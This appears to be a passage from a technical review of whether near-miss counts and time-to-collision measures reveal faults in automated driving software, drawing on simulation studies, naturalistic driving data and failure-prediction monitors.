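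Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, even new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop and then go if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but if a road worker is holding the sign, it should wait until the worker turns it round. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

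A heavy tail does not in itself make near misses misleading. On real roads, a million miles would still give a fair estimate of how often surprises of all kinds occur and how many end in near misses. In simulation, though, the car encounters only the surprises that someone has built in or that a generative model happens to produce. Near misses among those provide little evidence about surprises the simulation leaves out.

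### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A monitor might detect that the current scene is unlike anything in the training data, even if nobody can list the surprises in advance. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presented the best-known early example, SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. When trained on normal driving, the network reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error sets off an alarm.

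Stocco and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind in a simple simulator. They used three driving networks trained in good conditions, then added rain, snow, fog and darkness. The best version of the monitor predicted 405 of 526 crashes and departures from the road (77%). It raised false alarms in about 5% of safe periods in normal conditions and 12% in altered conditions, where only 28% of its alarms were correct. Some warnings came up to six seconds before the failure. The researchers caution that this may be partly because the simulated weather worsened gradually, which gave the monitor an unusually long time to detect trouble.

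SelfOracle runs outside the driving network and examines only the camera image. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this the main criticism of SelfOracle and uses the driving network's own uncertainty instead. One common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several copies of a network and measure how far their outputs disagree. Koopman argues that learned systems tend to be over-confident in exactly the situations they have not been trained for, and that concern applies here too.

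*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), a recent successor, combines signals from the whole stack. It trains a small network on the detected objects, predicted paths, planned path and control commands of Baidu's Apollo, an open-source modular stack. Apollo ran in the CARLA simulator, and its perception used simulated sensors. The table gives the share of moments in the last three seconds before a collision at which each monitor raised an alarm. Alarm thresholds were set to allow false alarms at 5% or 1% of safe moments.

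| Monitor | Motorway cut-in, 5% | Junction, 5% | Motorway cut-in, 1% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% | 8% | 24% |
| Internal signals | 47% | 76% | 18% | 54% |

At the 5% setting, the internal monitor's warnings came on average 2.3 to 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for warnings based on TTC. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the monitor on simulated scenarios chosen to expose its mistakes, which raised detection at the same setting to 54% and 78%.

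This is the best evidence for the fourth position, but it is weaker evidence about TTC in simulation than it seems. Cheng and colleagues computed TTC from what Apollo had perceived, as a car on the road would have to, so there was no TTC to any vehicle Apollo missed. A tester with access to the ground truth could have computed TTC to those vehicles too, but the study did not test that version. It is also unclear whether the monitor's advantage came from signs of malfunction. A monitor given only the detected objects did almost as well overall as the full one, and better than one given only the planned path and control commands. Much of what the full monitor learned may be a subtler way of recognising dangerous traffic.

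The monitor also learned from 33 collisions on the motorway and 110 at the junction. These examples were plentiful because Apollo crashed in a quarter of the motorway tests and half of the junction tests. A developer whose software collides once in a million runs would have almost no collisions to train a monitor on. False alarms would also matter more. If only one moment in a million came shortly before a collision, a monitor that flagged 47% of those moments and 5% of safe ones would be right about once in 106,000 alarms. It could still help an engineer choose which runs to review.

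### What an end-to-end stack leaves to measure

If an end-to-end system still produces object lists, a developer can score them in the usual way. Otherwise, the developer may be unable to identify missed detections and has only the input, the network's internal values, the planned path and the car's own motion to examine.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested which latent-space monitors predict failure in VAD, an end-to-end planner. They counted a plan as a failure if its path averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's or hit something the human had avoided. They scored each monitor by the probability that it would rate a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

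- The unfamiliarity of the camera image scored 0.50.
- The internal numbers that VAD uses for planning scored 0.84.
- The car's motion, its navigation command and its planned path together scored 0.90.
- Adding the internal numbers to that last group gave 0.89.

The internal numbers help predict failure, but the planned path and the car's state are just as informative, partly because the definition of failure depends on the planned path. When Advani and colleagues instead tested whether the path would pass within a metre of another road user, the internal numbers and the outputs predicted this equally well, at about 0.70. The poor result for unfamiliar images suggests that a planner often goes wrong in scenes that look familiar. It doesn't refute SelfOracle, because ordinary recorded drives contain less unfamiliar imagery than a simulated snowstorm. The tests were open-loop, so none of these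 failures led to a collision.

Some newer end-to-end models also write out their reasoning before choosing a path. The monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) check whether the path matches that reasoning. A car whose stated reason is to yield, for example, should not be accelerating. Among 100 cases, nine of them unsafe, one group of monitors flagged five or six of the unsafe cases but also 28 to 44 of the 91 safe ones. Versions that accounted for lanes did somewhat better. Some unsafe paths matched their stated reasons, so no consistency check can catch them.

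### Indicators that need checking too

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, gives internal measures a formal role. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. It also requires safety performance indicators to test that argument in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of an indicator as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". A developer might claim, for example, that the software makes a severe miss no more than once in 26,000 hours. If the fleet's records show a higher rate, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument or the software, even if nobody has crashed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard requires indicators and field feedback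 partly because unforeseen events from the heavy tail will continue after release.

The standard's definition allows indicators measured outside the software as well as inside it. A near-miss rate, for example, would qualify if it had a threshold attached to a claim. The standard is therefore compatible with both views, and it does not establish which measure gives the better warning.

A defender of near-miss measures can answer that TTC at least means the same thing for every vehicle, so an engineer can use it to compare Apollo, an end-to-end network and a human driver. An uncertainty score from one stack has no fixed relation to a score from another, and retraining can change its meaning within the same stack. A regulator can also film a junction and measure PET without anyone's permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to learn how often the software lost track of a cyclist.

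Internal signals need validating against crashes, just as near misses do. Hydén's group could compare its conflicts with real injury accidents. Stocco's and Cheng's teams could compare their monitors only with simulated collisions, and Kaul's team had no collisions. The share of dangerous situations in the 2022 formula serves the same purpose as Hydén's conversion factor. A developer can estimate that share from ordinary traffic, but needs crash data to check whether errors and dangerous situations coincide as rarely as the formula assumes.

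## Whether near misses and crashes share causes

Hydén's comparison of accidents with conflicts left open whether the two begin in the same way, a question called process validity. Cameras inside cars have since recorded what drivers were doing in the seconds before crashes and near misses. Engineers can study crashes by studying near misses if a near miss is a crash that a late reaction or good luck averted. But if the two usually have different causes, a fall in near misses is poor evidence of a fall in crashes.

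### What cameras in 100 cars recorded

Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded a year of ordinary driving. They captured 69 crashes and about 760 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid contact. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes:

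- The two must have the same or similar causal mechanisms.
- Their frequencies must be strongly associated under different settings.

Guo and colleagues thought the first condition would be very difficult, if not impossible, to test directly, so they compared how often contributing factors such as drowsiness or an icy road appeared in crashes and near-crashes. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near-crashes had 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. They cautiously concluded that there was no evidence of different mechanisms, but with so few crashes they could have missed a real difference.

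On the second condition, crashes and near-crashes rose and fell together across weather and lighting conditions, with R² values of 0.97 or more. Exposure probably explains much of this correlation, because people do most of their driving in clear weather and so have most of their crashes and near-crashes then. In a more informative comparison between drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes for that driver. This comparison has no obvious equivalent for an automated fleet, though, because cars running the same software are in effect one driver.

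The ratio of crashes to near-crashes also varied with traffic density, road alignment and road surface. Such variation biases risk estimates that pool crashes with near-crashes. Suppose distraction makes crashes four times as likely but near-crashes only twice as likely, and undistracted drivers have ten near-crashes for every crash. Pooling then gives a risk ratio of (4 + 10 × 2)/11 ≈ 2.2, well below the true ratio of 4 for crashes. In the 100-car data, pooling always lowered the estimate, so Guo and colleagues recommend treating a pooled estimate as a lower bound. They found this pattern for human risk factors, and it may not hold for changes to driving software.

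### Drivers who did not react

The largest difference in the study concerned what drivers did at the last moment. The final column of this table divides near-crashes by crashes.

| Events | Driver's response | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | reacted | 45 | 723 | 16 |
| All types | did not react | 23 | 37 | 1.6 |
| Conflict with the vehicle ahead | reacted | 5 | 377 | 75 |
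| Conflict with the vehicle ahead | did not react | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Overall there were about 11 near-crashes per crash. At that ratio, the 37 near-crashes without a reaction would correspond to about three such crashes, but there were 23.

Part of this difference follows from the definition. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) lists four criteria for a near-crash, including that someone had to take evasive action. If a driver heading for the car in front never reacts, the event will usually end in a crash or not be counted at all.

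Guo and colleagues did not regard the missing reactions as a problem, because they considered the causes of an event to be the risk factors that set it off and thought the driver's last response determines only the outcome. Knipling rejects this in *Naturalistic Driving Events*. He notes that three of the four main categories in a classic taxonomy of driver error are absent or faulty reactions, such as being asleep or failing to notice a hazard. Those three categories made up 65% of the known driver errors behind a national US sample of serious lorry crashes.

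The disagreement matters much more for software than for people. In the notation used earlier for Svensson's argument, Guo and colleagues count as causes only the factors that affect q, the probability that a dangerous situation arises. Knipling also counts those that affect f, the probability that nobody recovers in time. An engineer can ignore f when comparing groups of human drivers if f is about the same for each group, but not when comparing two faults in one driving stack if f differs greatly between them.

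Knipling also found that crashes and near-crashes differed in their precipitating factors, such as an object in the road. Across 54 of these factors, the two profiles had a correlation of only 0.18. This figure warrants some caution because 69 crashes spread over 54 categories leave many categories with one crash or none, and random variation alone would weaken the correlation. He also found that single-vehicle events made up 54% of the crashes but only 8% of the near-crashes, a difference that chance cannot explain.

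His evidence from lorries is more striking. He compared 915 safety-critical events recorded in lorries, mostly evasive manoeuvres, with the national sample of serious crashes. The lorry driver took no avoiding action in 1.5% of the events and 44% of the crashes. Drivers had fallen asleep in 0.1% of the events and 3.8% of the crashes. In another study he cites, such events were 1.9 times as likely when observers rated the driver as less fatigued, presumably because alert drivers brake and swerve more. Near-miss counts alone would therefore have made tired drivers look safer.

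### How many near-crashes correspond to one severe crash

Even when near-crashes and crashes share causes, the ratio between them depends on the type of encounter. In *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025) estimated this ratio from SHRP2, a US study that recorded 3,247 drivers over almost 80 million km. There were about 16 near-crashes per severe crash when a vehicle turned across another's path, and about 115 when the recorded car risked hitting the back of another. A turning near-crash therefore corresponds to about seven times as many severe crashes as a rear-end one.

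Bärgman and colleagues call these ratios multipliers and use them to correct estimates that combine several types. If Nᵢ is the number of near-crashes of type i and Mᵢ is the multiplier for that type, then

expected severe crashes = the sum of Nᵢ / Mᵢ over all types.

Suppose that human drivers have 1,150 rear-end near-crashes and 160 turning near-crashes over some distance, and that each of these totals corresponds to ten severe crashes of the same type. An automated system that drives the same distance prevents 90% of the rear-end events and 10% of the turning events.

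| Type | Near-crashes before | Near-crashes after | Severe crashes before | Severe crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,150 | 115 | 10 | 1 |
| Turning across a path | 160 | 144 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 1,310 | 259 | 20 | 10 |

The first system reduces near-crashes by 80% but severe crashes by only 50%. A second system that prevented 10% of the rear-end events and 90% of the turning events would also halve severe crashes but reduce near-crashes by only 20%. A developer who ranked the two by total near-crashes would wrongly conclude that the first was much safer, even though both halve severe crashes.

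The correction assumes that a system prevents the same share of severe crashes as of near-crashes within each type. Bärgman and colleagues warn that this assumption may often be unjustified, and that a system might even reduce near-crashes while causing more severe crashes. Suppose the first system has few rear-end near-crashes because it keeps long gaps, but it also fails to detect some stationary vehicles and hits 12 of them without braking. It then has 13 severe rear-end crashes instead of one, and 22 severe crashes in all. Severe crashes have risen by 10%, although near-crashes are still down by 80% and the multipliers still predict that severe crashes will fall by half. The prediction is wrong because the multipliers correct only for the mix of encounters, not for a new cause of crashes within one type.

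In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) call surrogate measures "reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for quantifying absolute risk". They note that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that there is no agreement on how dangerous a value between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds is. The correlation with crashes also changes with the context and the chosen threshold. They trust such measures only as the values approach zero, and they do not think extreme value theory solves the problem, because it depends on assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

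They object to treating near misses as a crash rate, but they still want models to learn from near misses. The SHRP2 multipliers suggest that even ranking near misses by danger is most reliable within one type of encounter. If a turning near-crash and a rear-end near-crash have the same TTC, TTC ranks them as equally dangerous, although the two types lead to severe crashes at very different rates.

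### Taking away the driver's reaction

If near misses are crashes that a reaction prevented, removing the reaction should turn them into crashes like real ones. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested this by simulating 131 rear-end near-crashes from SHRP2 with a driver who did not respond, so that the following car kept its speed from the moment the car ahead began to brake until it hit. They did the same with 378 episodes of everyday motorway driving that drones had filmed in Germany, and compared the results with 134 real rear-end crashes on German motorways, which investigators had reconstructed in detail. They then ran all the crashes again with a simulated automatic emergency braking system.

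| Source of crashes | Crashes | Closing speed of 10 km/h or less at the start | Crashes left with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 134 | 13% | 22 (16%) |
| Near-crashes | 131 | 75% | 12 (9%) |
| Everyday driving | 378 | 89% | 11 (3%) |

When the car ahead braked, the time from the start of its braking to the impact was similar in the crashes made from near-crashes and in the real crashes. However, the near-crash versions had much lower impact speeds, and the emergency braking system appeared more effective in them. Crashes made from everyday driving matched the real ones poorly in both timing and speed.

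Differences between the datasets explain some of the gap. The near-crashes came from American roads of all kinds, often at low speed, while the German database covers only crashes in which investigators suspected an injury. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, adds that in more than half of the real crashes the vehicle ahead did not brake at all. The following driver approached a slow or stationary vehicle at speed and responded too late or never. The method could not generate such crashes because it started from episodes in which the vehicle ahead braked. A more realistic driver model would not have closed the gap. Olleja notes that simulated drivers who respond late cause milder crashes than drivers who never respond.

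The experiment therefore supports the continuum for one kind of rear-end crash, in which a driver reacts too late when the car ahead brakes. It gives no such support for crashes at speed into a stationary vehicle, which can also occur when software fails to detect a parked lorry.

### Human lapses and software faults

*Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) describes the international standard ISO 34502, which sorts a machine's errors by dividing automated driving into perception, judgement and control. People err at the same three stages when they look away or fall asleep, misjudge a gap or a speed, or brake too gently. Although the stages correspond well enough, human and machine errors within them can follow very different patterns.

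Drivers look away from the road for varying lengths of time before looking back, and they adjust their glances to the danger. In a large set of recordings from Swedish and other roads, Olleja and two co-workers found that drivers began far fewer glances away as the time to collision with the car ahead got shorter, and that long glances became especially uncommon. A population of such drivers will react late by varying amounts. If a driver must brake within 2 seconds of a hazard appearing, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 seconds, the delay will be between 1 and 2 seconds in 11.7% of cases, leaving a thin margin, and longer than 2 seconds in 1.8%, causing a crash. In this example, there are about six near misses for each crash, and both result from the same kind of lapse.

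Software that sometimes detects a cyclist late can behave in much the same way. So can a planner that leaves too little room, or a module that wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait and corrects the prediction when she steps out. In these cases, a slightly larger error in timing or margin would cause a crash, so the continuum view has good theoretical support here. The similar timing in the Chalmers experiment is some evidence for it.

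Other software errors do not come in degrees. Suppose a stack reacts to nearly every hazard within 0.2 seconds but completely fails to detect one in a thousand. It never takes 1 to 2 seconds to react, so it has none of the near misses that a human driver would have, but the undetected hazards remain. Objects usually become easier to detect as the car approaches, so many detection failures become late detections, but some persist, as BEVFusion's did for 16 seconds.

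Luck can still avert a crash when neither party reacts. For example, a pedestrian half a metre across might walk at 1.5 m/s across the path of a car that is 2 m wide, 4.5 m long and travelling at 10 m/s. She is in the path for about 1.7 seconds, and the car takes 0.5 seconds to pass her line. If they arrive at random moments, the arrival times that lead to a collision span about 2.2 seconds, and those that give a PET below 1 second span 2 seconds. An undetected pedestrian therefore produces only about one near miss per collision, rather than the hundreds that make the method attractive, so a developer would gain little from counting them. An undetected stationary lorry that fills the lane produces no near misses, because the car cannot avoid it by luck.

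A driver asleep at the wheel is the closest human equivalent of software that never detects an object, and Knipling's figures show that near misses represented those drivers poorly. The analogy is limited because the sensors in those lorries flagged hard braking and swerving, whereas a simulator can compute TTC or PET even if nobody reacts.

Unfamiliar scenes, such as Koopman's road worker with a stop sign, are even harder to compare with human driving. People rarely misread that scene, so human driving data cannot provide a multiplier for the mistake.

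Automated systems and human drivers share the hazards of the road itself. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, examined nearly 3,000 human crashes, near-crashes and similar events for situations that might also be difficult for an automated system. It identifies blind turns and hills, hidden pedestrians, and lane changes near other vehicles. For example, a parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a driver. Human near misses are therefore a good source of scenarios to simulate. But the dissertation uses human events to infer what would be difficult for automated systems, so it cannot show how often those systems would fail.

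### Whether sorting by type solves the problem

Defenders of near misses can accept most of these findings but blame them on mixing different types of events. They would compare rear-end near misses with rear-end crashes and turning near misses with turning crashes. Even Knipling agrees that researchers may model specific events against tightly defined crashes, such as hard braking against forward collisions in traffic. Olleja accepts near-crashes as surrogates within a single scenario type if researchers sample and validate them properly. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injuries in automated-vehicle crashes, recommends that regulators monitor events by scenario instead of relying on total counts.

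Other studies sort near-crashes by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) had raters grade 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concludes that near-crashes can inform safety models for events of high and moderate severity, but that more work is needed on their validity for extreme crashes. Grading takes some judgement. McClafferty and Walker developed a four-level scale based on relative speed, time to collision and conflict type. They point out that drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to, so a violent manoeuvre does not prove that the danger was great.

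Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, tested whether sorting events by type makes near-crashes resemble crashes. They took only the events in the 100-car study in which the recorded car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle ahead. Using two methods from extreme value statistics, they found a severe discrepancy between the near-crashes and the crashes with both.

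They judged that these crashes had little relevance for improving safety, so their conclusion is less damaging to near misses than it first appears. Their judgment is plausible, because by Knipling's count only 12 of the study's 69 crashes caused an injury or led to a police report, and many of the rest may have been gentle bumps. A defender of near misses can fairly say that the comparison used the wrong crashes, but then the same small sample cannot show that sorting works.

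A more basic difficulty is that a conflict type describes how the vehicles were moving, and different driver errors can lead to the same movements. In the table of drivers' reactions, the single type "conflict with the vehicle ahead" had 75 near-crashes per crash when the driver reacted and no near-crashes when the driver did not. The Chalmers experiment also showed that "rear-end" covers both following too closely and running into slow or stationary traffic.

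An engineer can split the types further, but each new group needs its own multiplier and enough crashes to estimate it. SHRP2 captured 125 rear-end crashes in nearly 4,000 driver-years. Dividing them equally into four groups leaves about 31 in each, which by the 1/√m rule gives a relative error of about 18% from chance alone. That error is tolerable when studying human drivers, but the developer of a new driving stack may have no crashes to divide, and the next update could change the multipliers anyway.

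For driving software, sorting simulated runs by the software's error is more promising than sorting them by geometry. The developer of a modular stack can separate runs in which perception detected a pedestrian late from those in which it never detected her. If 200 late detections end in 190 near misses and ten collisions, the multiplier is 19 near misses per collision, and it should hold as long as updates don't change the distribution of delays or the car's braking. When the software never detects the pedestrian, the multiplier in the crossing example is about one, and when it never detects a stationary lorry in the lane, the multiplier is zero, so the developer has to count missed detections directly.

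## Which machine failures time-to-collision registers and which it misses

Testers who sort simulated runs by the software's error need to know which errors lower time-to-collision (TTC). Some errors bring the car steadily closer to something, so TTC falls well before impact. Others, such as driving past a stopped school bus, may never put the car on a collision course, so TTC may miss them. The result also depends on whether the tester calculates TTC from the true positions and speeds or from those the software perceived.

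### Ground truth or the software's own view

TTC can be calculated from the simulator's ground truth, which includes everything in the scene, or from the software's perception, which includes only what the software has detected (perceived TTC). The two values are identical in an object-level simulator that gives the planner the exact scene, but they can differ greatly in a sensor-level one.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 48 m ahead. It can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 12 m to stop. The software detects her only after 3.4 seconds.

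| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Ground-truth TTC (s) | Perceived TTC (s) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 48 | 4.0 | none | |
| 2.5 | 18 | 1.5 | none | usual near-miss threshold |
| 3.0 | 12 | 1.0 | none | last moment to start braking |
| 3.4 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | software detects her and brakes |
| 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | collision at 27 km/h |

Ground-truth TTC falls below the threshold half a second before the car's last chance to stop, but perceived TTC is undefined until 0.4 seconds after that chance. If the software never detects her, the car hits her at 43 km/h and the log of perceived TTC shows no sign of danger.

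Ground-truth TTC can also make the software look worse than it is, because it includes people whom no sensor could have seen. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) reports that a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. In a simulation of such an event, ground-truth TTC could start to fall while the SUV still hid the child. A tester therefore has to check when the child became visible before blaming the software for a late detection.

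Comparing ground-truth TTC with perceived TTC can help identify the error. If ground-truth TTC is low and perceived TTC is undefined, the software missed an object or the object was hidden. If perceived TTC is low but nothing is there, the software is reacting to a phantom object. If both are low, perception is probably working, and the tester should look at prediction, planning or the other road user. The braking-weighted error metrics of Kaul and colleagues start from similar comparisons.

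The table applies both versions to seven kinds of failure.

| Failure | Ground-truth TTC | Perceived TTC | Near misses before a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | falls during the approach | starts late | usually |
| Object never detected | falls to zero | no value | few or none |
| Flickering detection | falls during the approach | comes and goes | usually |
| Wrong prediction of another's path | depends on the projection | depends on the projection | often |
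| Braking for nothing | no value ahead, but may fall for a vehicle behind | falls towards the phantom | only with a close follower |
| Illegal manoeuvre with nobody in the way | no value | no value | no |
| Striking a fixed object | falls if the calculation includes the object | falls if the software has also detected it | sometimes |

### Late, flickering and missing detections

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found several of these failures in a 2021 version of Baidu's Apollo. They generated 1,200 five-second scenes in a simulator, selected those where Apollo's perception disagreed with the ground truth close to the car's path, and ran them for up to 45 seconds. Eleven of these runs ended badly, eight of them in collisions. The simulator could not reproduce Apollo's radar, so the car had only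 cameras and lidar.

In one run, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the street and hit it while turning left. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, there was no collision. Ground-truth TTC would have registered the deer, but perhaps late, because a straight-line projection does not follow a turning car's path. If the car turns at 5 m/s with a 10 m radius, the projection misses an animal in the car's path until it is about 5 m away, so TTC has no value until about 1 second before impact.

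In another run, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames during the four seconds before the crash. It had planned a path that accounted for the pedestrian, then lost them for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, too late to stop. Perceived TTC would have had values in many of the frames before the crash, so its minimum could have revealed the danger even though the planner kept losing the pedestrian.

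Late detection of a pedestrian can cause failures other than hitting that pedestrian. In some runs, Apollo slowed in time but then followed the pedestrian while trying to keep to its planned path, and ended up in the wrong lane. In one case it hit the pavement. A tester who computed TTC only between road users would have recorded at most a near miss with the pedestrian.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured how much perception errors reduce time-to-collision (TTC). They simulated an emergency-braking controller that acts when perceived TTC falls below 1.2 seconds. With normal perception, no motorway run ended in a collision. When the controller lost track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, it braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision.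 Minimum TTC fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. The 0.7 is presumably an average, since TTC reaches zero in a collision. The study introduced these errors deliberately, so the 27.3% does not estimate how often collisions would happen on the road.

In stop-and-go traffic, the same kind of error caused fewer collisions but many more close approaches. The car came within 1 m of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. This is good evidence that near misses can reveal temporary detection failures, and it suggests that a developer could find such a fault through near misses in slow traffic before it causes collisions on motorways.

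Smaller errors had a similar effect. When the software overestimated distances by 20%, braking on motorways started half a second late on average, and minimum TTC fell below 1 second in 18.7% of runs. At a steady closing speed, this error would also inflate perceived TTC by 20%, so a true TTC of 1.25 seconds would appear to be 1.5 seconds.

When detections flickered, with objects appearing and disappearing from frame to frame, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) rose to 2.7 times its normal level. A tester can look for this pattern even in runs where TTC never gets low.

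### When someone else prevents the crash

Minimum TTC does not reveal who prevented a collision. Here are four other endings to the pedestrian example.

| What happens | Lowest ground-truth TTC | Lowest perceived TTC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects her at 2.8 s and brakes | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | car stops 2.4 m short |
| Software never detects her, and she stays | 0 | none | collision at 43 km/h |
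| Software never detects her, but she is out of the lane by 3.2 s | 0.8 s | none | car passes at 43 km/h |
| Software never detects her, but she is out of the lane by 2.2 s | 1.8 s | none | car passes at 43 km/h |

Minimum time-to-collision (TTC) can be almost the same when the software brakes late for a pedestrian and when it fails to respond at all but she gets out of the way just in time. If she moves a second earlier, minimum TTC stays above the usual threshold, so the run doesn't count as a near miss and the software that failed completely scores as safer than the software that braked late.

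Testers can use two methods to find simulated runs in which the other road user prevented a collision. The first is to look for low TTCs at which the tested car neither braked nor steered, with a threshold of, say, 3 seconds to include cases where the other road user reacted early. The second is to repeat the run with the other road user standing still or keeping to the original course. This will turn some harmless encounters into collisions, because people routinely make small adjustments for one another, so an engineer still has to judge whether the car depended on an adjustment that other road users can't reasonably be expected to make.

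### Wrong predictions and the choice of projection

TTC also assumes that everyone will keep the same speed and direction. If the software wrongly predicts that a walking pedestrian will stop at the kerb, TTC can register the danger because it projects her path into the road. But if the software wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will stay there, TTC relies on the same wrong assumption and is undefined until the car starts to move across.

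Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, compared three measures that make different predictions:

- TTC considers only a vehicle ahead in roughly the same lane, and assumes that neither vehicle changes speed.
- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading while the tested car avoids them as best it can. It measures how hard the car would have to brake or steer.
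- The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), from NHTSA, assumes that one other vehicle does its worst to cause a collision while the tested car does its best to escape.

To judge the alarms, Yan and colleagues worked backward from each crash to find when it became unavoidable. From that moment, no braking or steering within the tested car's limits could have prevented a collision, given what the other vehicles did next. A good measure should raise an alarm by then. The table gives the results for four simulated encounters and one real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the simulated encounters, the alarm threshold for both TTC and MPrISM was 1 second.

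| Encounter | Crash? | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested car overtakes | no | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
| Another car changes into the next lane | no | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
| Another car cuts in | yes | missed | missed | alarm in time |
| Both cars move into the same lane | yes | missed | missed | missed |
| Driver fails to give way at a roundabout | yes | missed | alarm 0.5 s early | alarm 0.7 s early |

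TTC missed all three crashes because the other vehicle was not ahead in the same lane. Even MPrISM missed one, because it represented each car as a circle, and the circles did not overlap when the cars' rectangular outlines would have.

Yan and colleagues then scored the measures on 5,050 simulated motorway trips, 50 of which ended in a crash, at a range of alarm thresholds. MPrISM caught the largest share of dangerous moments but had the lowest share of correct alarms over most of the range. PCM caught more than TTC, with a similar share of correct alarms. TTC had the worst overall balance between hits and false alarms. All three generally caught fewer dangerous moments when the alarm had to come half a second or a second before the crash became unavoidable.

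These results are limited evidence against near-miss counts. The researchers knew of no objective way to identify a near miss, so they counted every alarm on a trip without a crash as false, including alarms for genuine near misses. Their version of TTC also ignored vehicles in other lanes and could not register a car running into the tested car from behind. The study is good evidence that TTC limited to one lane misses many crashes, but it does not establish how well near misses would reveal a fault over thousands of runs. It also does not cover perception errors, because all three measures used the exact positions from the simulation.

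### Braking for nothing

When software brakes for something that isn't there, there is no real object ahead from which to calculate ground-truth TTC. Any danger of collision comes from behind. Suppose another car follows 30 m behind, both at 20 m/s. If the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, the follower's TTC is still about 10 seconds. If it brakes for 2 seconds and the follower does not react, TTC falls to 1.5 seconds. If the follower brakes equally hard after 1 second, TTC stays at 3.5 seconds or more. Most phantom braking would therefore produce no near miss, and none of it would in a simulation without following traffic.

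In the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. Nearly three-quarters of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. There were no collisions, but headway fell below 1.2 seconds straight after the braking in 38.7% of the affected runs. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind.

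Hard braking can also injure people inside the car when no other vehicle is nearby. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes injury records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US workplace safety agency. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox drivers described repeated sudden braking, sometimes for nonexistent debris. Both companies pointed to the large distances their test fleets had driven, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

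These injuries could happen without any low ground-truth TTC. A tester can find the fault more directly by looking for hard braking with nothing in the car's path. Counting all hard braking would mix phantom braking with responses to real emergencies, and a developer who tried to reduce that count could end up with a car that brakes too gently in a real emergency.

### Passing a school bus

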